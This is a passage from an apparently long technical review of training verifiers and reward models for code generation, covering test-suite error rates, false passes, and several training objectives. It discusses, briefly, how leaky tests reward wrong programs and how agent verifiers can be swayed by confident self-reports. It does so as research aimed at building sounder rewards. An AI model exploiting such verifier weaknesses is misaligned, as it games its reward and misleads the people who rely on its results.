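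Orlanski and colleagues measured false positive rates on random subsets of the CodeContests tests. These rates appear to be the share of passing programs that are wrong, rather than the share of wrong programs that pass. With one test, the rates were 86.3% for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and 79.6% for one with 3 billion. With ten tests, they were 60.1% and 51.2%. The same paper reports that the first ten tests removed 90% to 97% of candidates, which could not happen if more than half of the wrong programs had passed. The results are consistent if more than half of the few programs that passed all ten tests were wrong.

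### How accurate real test suites are

Researchers measure a test suite's accuracy by running it on programs whose correctness they already know. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that they reject. In the notation above, these rates are 1 − b and 1 − a, respectively.

Wang and colleagues took 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 contest problems, each already marked correct or incorrect, and ran them on two sets of tests. The original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems, mainly because of invalid inputs and missing checkers. Their replacement, CodeContests+, uses one language model to write a program that generates inputs and another to write a program that checks whether the inputs are valid. With a similar number of tests, CodeContests+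 had nearly twice as many problems on which the tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones.

Some of the failures researchers have collected may therefore be mislabelled. Orlanski and colleagues used contest problems from CodeContests, and only 36% of those problems had any passing program. For some of the others, broken tests may have rejected correct programs. Training on pairs of passing and failing programs partly protects against this, because a problem with no passing program yields no pairs. But a verifier that learns from one program at a time would receive all of those failures as negatives.

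Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared more test suites on about 11 million solutions. To make their own suite, they had GPT-5 write tests, ran them on known correct and incorrect programs, and returned the errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair.

| Test suite | Average tests per problem | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 81.5% |
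| CodeContests+, smallest version | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, middle version | 62 | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | not reported | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4% | 90.9% |

Adding tests to CodeContests+ caught more wrong programs but rejected slightly more correct ones, because each extra test could be wrong. The comparison favours CodeContests-O, since its tests were tuned on programs from the same pool later used to score them. But its rates were already 86.0% and 89.4% before any repair.

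The two teams' results for the original CodeContests are hard to reconcile. If the tests for 4,000 of the 10,166 problems reject at least 90% of correct programs, the true positive rate averaged across problems can't exceed 65%, yet Cai and colleagues report 85%. They first discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the public examples, and they also tried checkers on every suite. These steps may account for much of the gap.

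If tests pass 10% of wrong programs, a weak generator's wrong programs can outnumber its correct ones among those labelled correct. At the error rates of the largest CodeContests+ version, if 5% of a generator's programs were correct, 71% of those labelled correct would be wrong. The real figure is probably lower, because the wrong programs in these measurements came from human contestants, and Orlanski and colleagues found that generators' wrong programs tend to fail on many inputs instead of only on rare cases.

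Both kinds of error seem to affect training. Cai and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each suite as the reward and tested the resulting models on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. The model solved 34.6% of the problems after training with CodeContests-O, 29.6% with the largest CodeContests+ version and 26.5% with HardTests. The last two suites reject about the same share of wrong programs, but HardTests also rejects nearly a third of the correct ones.

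*AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, reports that its generated tests scored 100% on both measures on a fixed collection of programs after experts improved them. A new generator may still make a mistake that is missing from the collection. Tests for whole software projects have gaps too. Rajan's audit of two benchmarks, cited in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

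### A controlled test of leaky suites

Zhang's study measured how false passes affect a generator during reinforcement learning. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. Both versions of the experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks and differed only in the tests used as the reward. One used the original tests, and the other used MBPP+, a much larger set of generated tests with about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, then scored all the resulting models on 292 other tasks using MBPP+ tests.

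Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the MBPP+ tests. This audit predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks it flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the MBPP+ tests, compared with 2% on the other 173.

The leaky tests did little measurable harm to the generator. The model trained on the larger suite finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable gap. False passes made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching new ones. The share of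 false passes also didn't grow in 800-step runs on two other small models. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

Zhang also found many errors in the larger suite, MBPP+. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it, a detailed audit confirmed only 47.6% as wrong, so counting every failure as a false pass would have given about twice as many as the audit confirmed. The other programs included correct ones rejected by a faulty test, ones tested on inputs that broke the task's rules, and ones that ran out of time. The estimated share of wrong programs started at 69% and fell as the audit uncovered more of these cases.

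### Why repeatable errors harm a verifier more than random ones

Zhang's result is less reassuring for verifiers, which the study didn't train. A generator rewarded for both correct programs and false passes can still get better at writing correct ones. But a verifier's only task is to tell the two apart, and a false pass in its training data trains it to score both near 1.

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a faulty system flips 15% of all labels at random. Of 1,000 programs with 50 correct, about 43 correct programs and 143 wrong ones would be labelled as passes, so 77% of the programs labelled as passes would be wrong. But those 143 programs look just like the 807 correctly labelled wrong ones. With enough data, a verifier would learn to score correct programs around 0.85 and wrong ones around 0.15. These probabilities would be inaccurate, but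 the verifier would still rank correct programs above wrong ones.

Now suppose the only errors are 19 false passes, all programs like B that start counting from 1 and pass because the suite has no negative input. The class is much cleaner, with 28% of its labels wrong, but the errors share a visible feature. Every program with that feature is labelled as a pass, so a verifier that learns its data perfectly will score them all near 1. Collecting more programs only adds more examples of the same error. If test writers often forget negative numbers or empty lists, the verifier may also learn to overlook mistakes in handling them on new problems.

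Research on generators supports the same conclusion. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which random, constantly changing errors at rates of up to 15% did little harm to reinforcement learning. Systematic false passes did more harm in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also cites. Training either levelled off at a worse result or collapsed, depending on the pattern of errors.

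Some repeatable errors cancel out when attempts at the same problem are compared. Wu and colleagues note that all attempts are run on the same tests, so a wrong expected output that lowers every pass rate equally does not affect the comparison. Errors that depend on the program, like the one that accepts Program B, do not cancel out.

The closest evidence on verifiers themselves comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared their DeepCoder verifier with the one trained on KodCode, whose tests were written by a model. They used each verifier to provide the reward for training the same generator on a third set of problems, rStarCoder. The table shows the average share of the generator's programs that were correct after training, and the result when rStarCoder's own tests provided the reward.

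| Source of the reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on DeepCoder rollouts | 24.50% | 30.75% | 15.95% |
| Verifier trained on KodCode rollouts | 23.79% | 28.19% | 11.58% |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30% | 29.44% | 13.19% |

On all three benchmarks, the DeepCoder verifier did better than running the synthetic tests, while the KodCode verifier did worse on two of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the tests. That is plausible, but the collections also contain different problems, and a verifier trained on contest problems might do better on contest benchmarks regardless of how accurate its labels are. One could separate the two explanations by labelling the same programs with a weak and a strong test suite, then training a verifier on each set of labels.

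### Checks to run before using the labels

Most faults in a test suite show up cheaply, before anyone trains a verifier on its labels.

1. **Run known correct programs.** Use several solutions by different authors for each problem, since a single reference solution can't reveal a missing checker. Wang and colleagues kept only problems where the tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.
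2. **Run known wrong programs.** Include one that always prints the same value and one that stores the answers to the examples in the problem statement. The AlphaCode team also required at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different expected outputs, which stops a constant answer from passing.
3. **Try to fool the validator and the checker.** Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, do this with a language model that tries four things: an invalid input that the validator should reject, an unusual but valid input that it should accept, a wrong output that looks right, and a correct output that differs from the reference. They repair the validator or checker whenever one of these gets the wrong verdict. Fewer than 5% of cases needed a human expert.
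4. **Look for gaps with the generator's own programs.** Zhang's audit needs only 16 samples per task and a second set of tests. In that study, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the suspected false passes, so repairing a few suites by hand can go a long way.
5. **Add tests aimed at particular programs.** Shi and colleagues give their model a suspect program and ask for an input that breaks it. A new test counts only if the input is valid, the reference solution passes and the suspect program fails. The reference solution supplies the expected output, so the model can't invent a wrong one.
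6. **Use different models when voting on expected outputs.** With four solutions per problem, Wu and colleagues gained 2.6 percentage points in accuracy by taking two from each of two model families instead of all four from one. They also found it worth searching for empty expected outputs.
7. **Repeat some runs with a longer time limit.** A program whose verdict changes between identical runs has an unreliable label. If many failures become passes when the limit is doubled, the tests are partly measuring the speed of the machine.
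8. **Read a sample from the class that is more at risk.** For a problem that the generator rarely solves, this means the passes, and for one that it nearly always solves, the failures. A strong model can help with the reading. In Zhang's study, GPT-5.6 separated the small models' confirmed false passes from genuine passes with an AUC of about 0.96. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached about 0.89 on the same task but only 0.62 on false passes that it had written itself, so it would have been a poor auditor of its own programs.

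## Training objectives: classifiers, rankers and verifiers that reason first

A training objective turns a verifier's output and the execution label into a single number, the loss, which training lowers. The objective determines whether the verifier produces a probability, a score that is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, or a written argument followed by a verdict. It also determines which failures the verifier can learn from.

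### CodeRL: predicting one of four outcomes

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a verifier, which they called a critic, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, run but fail at least one test, or pass all its tests. Of the three perfect-square programs, A passes, B fails a test and C crashes.

The critic is a small language model that reads the problem description D and the program W.

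1. For each token it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.
2. Max-pooling merges these lists into one by keeping the largest value at each position. A strong signal from a single token, such as the 1 in Program B's `k = 1`, can therefore survive, where averaging would dilute it.
3. A final layer converts the merged list into four probabilities that add up to 1.
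4. The loss is −log p(u | W, D), where u is the outcome that the tests produced.

Suppose the critic gives Program B a 5% chance of failing to compile, 15% of crashing, 30% of failing a test and 50% of passing. The true outcome is a failed test, so the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If training raises the predicted chance of a failed test to 60%, the loss drops to about 0.51.

Le and colleagues first trained their generator, a CodeT5 model with 770 million parameters, to imitate human solutions. They then froze it, sampled programs from it and trained a much smaller critic on the results. Freezing the generator keeps the critic's training data from shifting while the critic learns. They also added the human solutions in APPS, about 23 per problem, as passing examples. Most of the passing examples were therefore probably written by people, while all the failing ones came from the generator,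 so the critic may have learned partly to tell human code from generated code.

The critic's main job was to guide the generator's reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues set a return, or reward, for each outcome by hand: −1.0 for a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for a failed test and +1.0 for a pass. From this they subtracted the return of a baseline, which is the program the generator writes when it always picks its most likely token. The critic then spread the difference over the program's tokens:

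weight of token t = (r(W) − r(baseline)) × q(t).

Here q(t) is the probability the critic assigns to the actual outcome u from token t's hidden state alone, before pooling.

Suppose the baseline program is A, which earns +1.0, and the sample is B. The difference is −1.3. If q is 0.2 at an early token and 0.7 at the faulty token `1`, the weights are −0.26 and −0.91, so training discourages the faulty token most. Now suppose the baseline is C, which earns −0.6. The difference is +0.3, so training makes B more likely even though it is wrong. The faulty token still has the largest q, so training encourages it most.

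Le and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured what share of the 5,000 APPS test problems the generator solved.

| Training after the first round of imitation | Solved with one program | Solved with five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| More imitation only | 1.50% | 2.26% |
| Baseline, no critic | 1.62% | 2.44% |
| Critic, no baseline | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Baseline, with token weights that shrink steadily along the program | 1.64% | 2.58% |
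| Baseline and critic | 2.20% | 3.10% |

With the critic added, the baseline solved 29 more problems with one program. But the full method solved only ten more than the generator did with no further training. It improved on interview-level problems but fell slightly on introductory ones, from 6.6% to 6.2%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation loss also made the generator worse, with a rate of 1.64%.

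These results measure the generator, so they are only weak evidence of how well the critic judges programs. In the only direct measurement, a critic built on the small version of GPT-2 correctly predicted the outcome for over 75% of sampled programs. When few programs pass, a critic could reach that accuracy without recognising any correct program.

For new problems, Le and colleagues trained a second critic to predict only whether a program fails or passes. It scores each partial version of a program that passed the example tests in the problem statement, and the generator restarts from the highest-scoring version. With 1,000 samples per problem, restarting raised the share of problems with at least one correct program from 17.8% to 19.4%. When every sample failed the example tests, they sent the failed program that the critic scored highest to a repair model, which raised the share to 21.0%.

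CodeRL gets its token scores from labels for whole programs. Process reward models are verifiers that learn from a label for each step of a solution. Orlanski and colleagues decided against them because step labels are expensive and scoring every step takes several passes through the model for each program.

### CodeRanker: how much detail to predict

CodeRL's four outcomes are one of many possible sets of labels. Inala and colleagues trained CodeRanker on five sets to find out how much detail helps. Each version of CodeRanker uses the same loss as CodeRL's critic, −log of the probability given to the true class. The network is CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model that reads the problem and program together, up to 512 tokens, and classifies them from one summary state.

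Once trained, every version ranks programs by the probability of the class "correct", so the failure classes matter only during training, where they make the network learn to detect how programs fail. The table gives the correct answers for Programs B and C, and the share of 600 validation problems for which CodeRanker's top choice out of 100 programs was correct.

| Labelling task | Answer for B | Answer for C | Codex | GPT-Neo 125M |
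|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (2 classes) | wrong | wrong | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Three-way (3) | wrong output | execution error | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Kinds of wrong output (11) | whole number off by at most 10 | execution error | 36.5% | 6.5% |
| Kinds of execution error (12) | wrong output | undefined name | 38.6% | 5.7% |
| Kinds of execution error, plus line (12) | wrong output, line −1 | undefined name, line 2 | 37.1% | 6.5% |
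| No ranker | | | 26.0% | 1.4% |

The last labelling task adds a second prediction. The network compares a learned vector S with the hidden state T of every line break and converts the results into probabilities:

P(line i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ).

Inala and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail labels did significantly worse than finer labels, especially for small generators. This holds for GPT-Neo 125M, where pass-or-fail labels came last and rankers trained with the best alternatives found correct programs for about 14 more problems. The results for Codex are mixed, with pass-or-fail labels beating two of the four finer schemes. The best scheme still led pass-or-fail by 12 problems, nearly as many as with GPT-Neo, but this lead matters less because the ranker already succeeds on more than a third of the problems.

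Their explanation is that harder classification tasks act as regularisers, meaning that they discourage the network from memorising its training data. GPT-Neo 125M supplied about 10,000 correct programs and 370,000 wrong ones, against 70,000 and 320,000 for Codex. With two classes, all 370,000 failures carry the same label, and the network can learn what sets correct programs apart only by contrast with a small group of successes. Finer labels give it something to learn from the differences between failures. (Inala and colleagues also gave the rarer classes more weight in the loss.)

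Learning to avoid crashes, which made up 59% of that generator's failures, can't fully explain why finer labels help. The network trained on kinds of wrong output and the one trained on error lines both scored 6.5%, yet the first chose a program that ran without crashing for only 59% of problems and the second for 88%. The two networks seem to have learned different skills that raised the score by about the same amount. None of the five tasks subdivides both crashes and wrong outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would add up.

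The differences between schemes are small, and Inala and colleagues used each ranker's score on these same 600 problems to decide when to stop training it. The gain from using a trained ranker at all is much clearer. Ranking GPT-Neo's programs by the probability GPT-Neo gave them solved 1.0% of problems, which is worse than picking a program at random.

### The Bradley-Terry loss: learning from pairs

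Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the programs, and a pairwise loss trains for order directly. The usual one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, each item has a hidden strength, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) turns this into

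P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A small layer on top of a language model produces the score r. For a correct program c⁺ and a wrong program c⁻ written for the same problem, Zhu and colleagues minimise

−log σ(r(c⁺) − r(c⁻)).

Suppose Program A passes its tests, Programs B and C fail, and a verifier scores them 2, 1 and −3. The pair A and B has a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31, while A and C have a gap of 5 and a loss of 0.007. The gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is about 40 times as large for the first pair. Once C is easy to reject, training therefore mostly widens the gap between A and B. The loss does not determine the order of B and C, because both fail, unless researchers also form pairs by pass rate.

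There are two arguments for training on pairs of programs rather than single labels. *SemOPT* (2026), which trains a reward model for code that sets up optimisation problems, argues that pairs provide more training examples. For instance, 20 correct and 80 wrong programs make 1,600 pairs, although these add no new test results and so are much less useful than 1,600 fresh programs. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), which trains verifiers with both kinds of loss, hypothesises that relative scores are easier to learn than absolute ones.

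There is good reason to expect this, because both programs in a pair answer the same problem. The verifier therefore can't lower its loss by recognising hard problems and has to use the code itself.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) compared judging programs separately with judging them in pairs, although it used a prompted model instead of training one. The model saw 500 pairs, each with one accepted and one wrong contest program. When it judged each program alone, it was right about both members of a pair 59.2% of the time. When it saw the two together, it picked the accepted one 86.2% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the first task is harder to pass by luck. The published accuracies imply that the model gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs. Choosing at random in those pairs would raise the accuracy of the separate judgements to about 79%, leaving comparison with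 an advantage of about seven points.

With a pairwise loss, a single score doesn't show how likely a program is to be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and −3 therefore fit the data as well as 102, 101 and 97. The shift can differ between problems, so a score of 2 may mean "probably correct" on one problem and "probably wrong" on another. Getting probabilities requires an extra calibration step that maps scores to observed success rates.

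Test results also fit the Bradley-Terry model less well than human preferences do. People disagree about which of two answers is better, so the loss is lowest when the gap between the answers' scores reflects how often each one wins. A correct program always beats a wrong one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Orlanski and colleagues limit their verifier's output to values between 0 and 1 and describe it as the probability that a program passes all its tests. Their pairwise loss doesn't enforce that meaning. As they write the formula, the gap between the scores of a correct and a wrong program can't exceed 1, so the loss, unusually, can't fall below 0.31, even for a perfect verifier. Training would keep pushing the score of every correct program towards 1 and of every wrong one towards 0, however uncertain the case.

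A loss on single programs avoids these problems. If s is the verifier's estimated chance of success, cross-entropy, the standard choice, is −log s for a passing program and −log(1 − s) for a failing one. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) also uses the squared error, (s − r)², where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a verifier gives Program B, which fails, a score of 0.6, the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 and the squared error is 0.36. If it gives 0.99 instead, the losses are 4.6 and 0.98. Squared error cannot exceed 1, so a mislabelled program does less damage to training. Either loss can also use failures on problems where no program passed.

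### YES or NO: scoring the work of agents

The record of a coding agent's work is far longer than CodeRanker's 512-token input limit. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a verifier trained from a general language model. Its input is the problem, the agent's actions and their results, and the current changes to the code. It learns to output YES if the agent solved the problem and NO if it didn't.

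The score comes from the probabilities of those two words. If l_y and l_n are their logarithms, then

r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)).

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.6, NO 0.2, and all other words the remaining 0.2. The score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. This is still a pass-or-fail classifier, but it uses the language model's existing output layer, so there is no new layer to train from scratch. The score has the form of a probability but may be inaccurate. Shum and colleagues found that calibration error differed sevenfold between small and large training sets.

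Long records are also a problem because they contain much besides the code. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that verifiers of this kind rely heavily on the agent's stated thoughts and less on the final change to the code. In one failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the verifier's attention centred on such remarks and it predicted success. An agent that submitted Program B with the comment "this now handles every case" might get a higher score for the comment. Attention is only a rough guide to why a network reaches its answer, but the finding is plausible. Confident remarks probably go with success more often than not, so any objective that rewards predicting the outcome will reward using them. Removing the remarks from the input, or training on failures in which the agent sounded confident, might fix this, but changing the loss wouldn't.

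### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

A classifier has to score a program without writing out any reasoning. To classify Program B as wrong, it must account for what the loop does with a negative input. A verifier that writes its reasoning first can work through an input such as −5. Since k starts at 1, and 1 is already greater than −5, the function returns 1. The correct answer is 0, which is a smaller perfect square that is also greater than −5.

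Training checks only the verifier's final verdict against the execution labels, so the reasoning can take any form and nobody has to supply examples of it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues built the Aletheia testbed, first released in January 2026, to find out which parts of this procedure are worth the resources they use.

Each exercise in Aletheia is a problem with a list of two to five programs, all from the same generator. Exactly one passes every test, and the verifier must identify it. In the 50,000 training lists, the wrong programs pass at most half of their tests, so a list might contain Programs A and C. A list with A and B would belong to a separate evaluation set of near-misses, because B passes three quarters of its tests. Other evaluation sets use new problems of the same kind as those in training, programs from stronger generators, and programs with misleading additions such as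 a comment that the code is correct. Random guessing identifies the correct program in 32.1% of lists.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already taught to write out long reasoning. The full recipe uses GRPO and works like this for each list:

1. The verifier writes 16 answers, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
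2. A correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1.
3. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the 16 and divides by their standard deviation. The result is each answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 12 of the 16 verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75. Each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73.

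They then took away one ingredient at a time. To remove long reasoning, they started from ordinary Qwen models that give short explanations. To remove on-policy data, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of right and wrong answers prepared beforehand. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, applied to a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻ instead of two programs:

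−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π is the probability under the verifier in training, π₀ the probability under the model it started from, and β a constant, here 0.1. A halfway version of GRPO, called batch-online, makes four updates from each batch of answers before it writes new ones. To remove learning from wrong answers, they used RAFT, which samples answers as GRPO does but trains only on the right ones, with loss −log π(y⁺).

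The table gives average accuracy over the four evaluation sets, and the cost of one training step for the largest model.

| Recipe | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | Cost per step (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% | $36.99 |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% | $9.46 |
| Fixed data (DPO) | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% | $7.09 |
| Batch-online GRPO | 39.0% | 55.5% | 75.3% | $31.14 |
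| Right answers only (RAFT) | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% | $12.91 |

Long reasoning helped the largest verifier most, adding 26 points. Much of that gain came from length, since the reasoning model beat the ordinary one by only 8.4 points when both were limited to 4,096 tokens, and raising the limit to 16,384 added another 18. The two began as different models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On-policy data helped larger verifiers less, adding 23 points for the smallest and under 7 for the largest.

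After training, the verifier can also use more compute by generating several answers and taking a majority vote. This gave modest gains, but RAFT with eight votes still did worse than full GRPO with one.

### What "negatives" means in Aletheia

The difference between GRPO and RAFT is about 12.6 points on average across the three sizes. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute it to "negatives", by which they mean the verifier's own wrong verdicts, such as an answer that picks Program C over Program A. Failing programs appear in every list under every recipe, including RAFT, so the difference measures the benefit of learning from mistakes in judging, not the value of failing code as training data. Measuring that value would require changing the number or kind of wrong programs in the lists.

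Even as a measure of wrong verdicts, the figure covers two different effects. An answer with no readable verdict counts as wrong, and RAFT produced many of them: 27% for the smallest verifier, 15% for the middle one and 3% for the largest. Among readable answers only, the smallest RAFT verifier was right about 44% of the time, nearly the same as GRPO's 45%. For the largest, the gap among readable answers was about 15 points. So in the small model the missing ingredient was mostly the ability to finish an answer, which GRPO teaches by penalising bad formats, and in the large model it was better judgement. (Verifiers may leave the harder lists unanswered, so these adjusted figures are rough.)

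The gap between GRPO and RAFT also depends on the RAFT implementation. The version in the table learns from at most five right answers per list. Trained on all of them, the 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 51.2% instead of 67.2%, because easy lists supplied most of the data. With Olmo3-7B, a model from another family, the gap was 5.4 points. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained each verifier only once, so some of these differences could come from chance.

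Besides accuracy, they measured how well each verifier ordered the whole list by pass rate, using a rank correlation multiplied by 100. They report that wrong verdicts matter more for this task as verifiers grow. The gaps in their results are 7.2, 11.7 and 10.8, so the gap is larger for the two bigger verifiers than for the smallest, but it does not rise steadily with size.

The form of the verdict made little difference. A trial with the middle-sized verifier compared choosing from a pair of programs, choosing from a list, and scoring each program out of ten. Accuracy on pairs ranged from 77% to 80% and was highest with choosing from a list.

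### Critics that write feedback

A verdict helps a user choose between programs but doesn't help repair one. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that writes an analysis of a program, suggestions for improving it, and a final judgement of correct or incorrect. CriticGPT learned to write its comments from human ratings, whereas their method, CTRL, judges a critique by whether it leads a generator to a correct program.

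Both the critic and the generator started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the generator stayed fixed. Training had two stages.

In the first stage, the model wrote critiques using hints from the tests. For a correct program such as A, the hint is to give brief praise. For B it would include the failing case (input −5, expected output 0, actual output 1), and for C the code and the error message. Xie and colleagues then removed the hints and any critiques that mentioned them from the data, and trained the model to write the remaining critiques without hints.

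In the second stage, GRPO trained the critic on the results of its critiques. The critic wrote eight critiques of a program, the generator revised the program after each, and a critique received a reward of 1 if its revision passed all the tests. GRPO compares the rewards within each group of eight, so if three critiques of Program B lead to a correct revision, those three each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77.

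Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward from a partly written critique. The network's predictions were unstable. They suggest that a critique works as a whole, so it's hard to tell which part led to the reward. CodeRL faced a similar problem with programs and trained its critic to score individual tokens. GRPO doesn't score partial outputs and instead compares complete attempts.

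The share of CodeContests problems solved changed as follows. "Repaired" means wrong programs that became correct, and "broken" means correct programs that became wrong, both as a share of all problems.

| Feedback to the generator | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
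| Critique by the untrained model with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critique after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critique after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Without running tests, the fully trained critic gave advice as useful as that of an untrained model given the test results. With only the first stage of training, the critic helped the generator repair more programs but also led it to break nearly as many.

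The verdicts, by contrast, improved mostly in the first stage. Xie and colleagues measured them with F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over correct and incorrect programs. The score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage and only to 69.1 in the second. This is consistent with the reward, which doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right. If the critic calls Program A incorrect and the generator's revision still passes, the critique receives a reward of 1. CTRL is therefore a method for producing useful advice, and someone who needs only accurate verdicts should reward verdict accuracy directly.

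The reward also doesn't account for speed, except that programs must finish within the time limit of the training tests. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised with the critic's help timed out, up from 10.5% without feedback, although more of them were correct overall.

### Choosing an objective

A Bradley-Terry verifier is a sensible default for ranking many programs for the same problem. It scores each program only once, and because its training compares programs for the same problem, it can't reduce its loss by learning which problems are hard. The zero point of its scores is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the ranking, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score.

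A user deciding whether to accept a particular program, or whether to give up on a problem because every attempt looks bad, needs the probability that a program is correct. A classifier or a YES-or-NO verifier trained on single programs is the better choice for this, followed by a check of its calibration on new problems. It is also better when the generator fails so often that few problems have a correct program to pair with a wrong one.

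Finer failure labels take almost no extra work, since the tests already produce them. They are most useful when the generator is weak and correct programs are scarce. The three-way label is a cautious choice because it beat pass-or-fail labels for both generators in the CodeRanker comparison.

Reasoning verifiers suit cases with a few candidates where errors have serious consequences. Full GRPO for the 14-billion-parameter Aletheia verifier cost about $28,900 over 781 training steps. DPO cost about $5,500, including data preparation, and came within seven points of GRPO. DPO works poorly below about 7 billion parameters. The smallest DPO verifier gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time and did worse than guessing. CodeRanker's CodeBERT model, by comparison, trained in 12 hours on 16 older GPUs. A ranker ten times its size took almost four days for a quarter as many passes over the data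 and did slightly worse, so adding parameters without written reasoning doesn't reliably improve results.

Reasoning verifiers also need more compute after training. To pick one program out of 100, CodeRanker makes 100 short passes. An Aletheia verifier takes at most five programs at a time, so a knockout contest would require 25 lists, with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning for each. Its prompt also specifies that exactly one program is correct. In practice, a list may contain several correct programs or none, and a verifier trained this way has no way to reject them all. A fast ranker could cut 100 candidates to five, a reasoning verifier could choose one of those, and a classifier could check whether it is good enough to keep.

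CTRL's method is worth considering when the generator will get another attempt. It takes a lot of compute, because every reward requires a critique, a revised program and a test run. Xie and colleagues used 18,820 problems, four programs per problem, eight critiques per program and two passes over the data, or about 1.2 million revisions.

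## Programs that nearly pass: choosing hard negatives

Under a pairwise loss, a verifier learns almost nothing more from a failing program that it already scores far below a correct one. Most further learning comes from near-misses, also called hard negatives. These are also the failures most likely to be mislabeled, so it matters which ones go into the training data.

### Three ways to measure closeness

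A wrong program can be close to a correct one in its pass rate, its text, or the score a verifier gives it. Two more attempts at the perfect-square problem show that a program can be close by one of these measures and far by another. Program D is Program A with `<=` changed to `>=`. It returns 0 for 6 and 36 and loops forever on 0 and −5, so it fails all four tests. Program E is Program C with the missing import added, so it passes three tests and crashes only on −5.

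The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Program | Tests passed | Difference from A | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 4 of 4 | | 2.0 |
| B | 3 of 4 | one character | 1.8 |
| D | 0 of 4 | one character | −3.0 |
| E | 3 of 4 | different method | 2.5 |

Program B is a near-miss on all three measures. D is close only in its text. E shares little text with A, but it passes most tests, and this verifier wrongly ranks it above the correct program. A one-character change doesn't always break a program. If Program A counted down with `k = k - 1`, it would go through −1, −2 and −3, which have the same squares as 1, 2 and 3, and still pass every test.

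Each measure has a weakness. The pass rate depends on the test suite. Textual similarity is high for almost any two programs from one generator. Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared program embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.93 in lists of near-misses and 0.89 in lists of easier failures, a small difference. The verifier's score changes during training, so a near-miss by this measure may be an easy failure a few hundred steps later.

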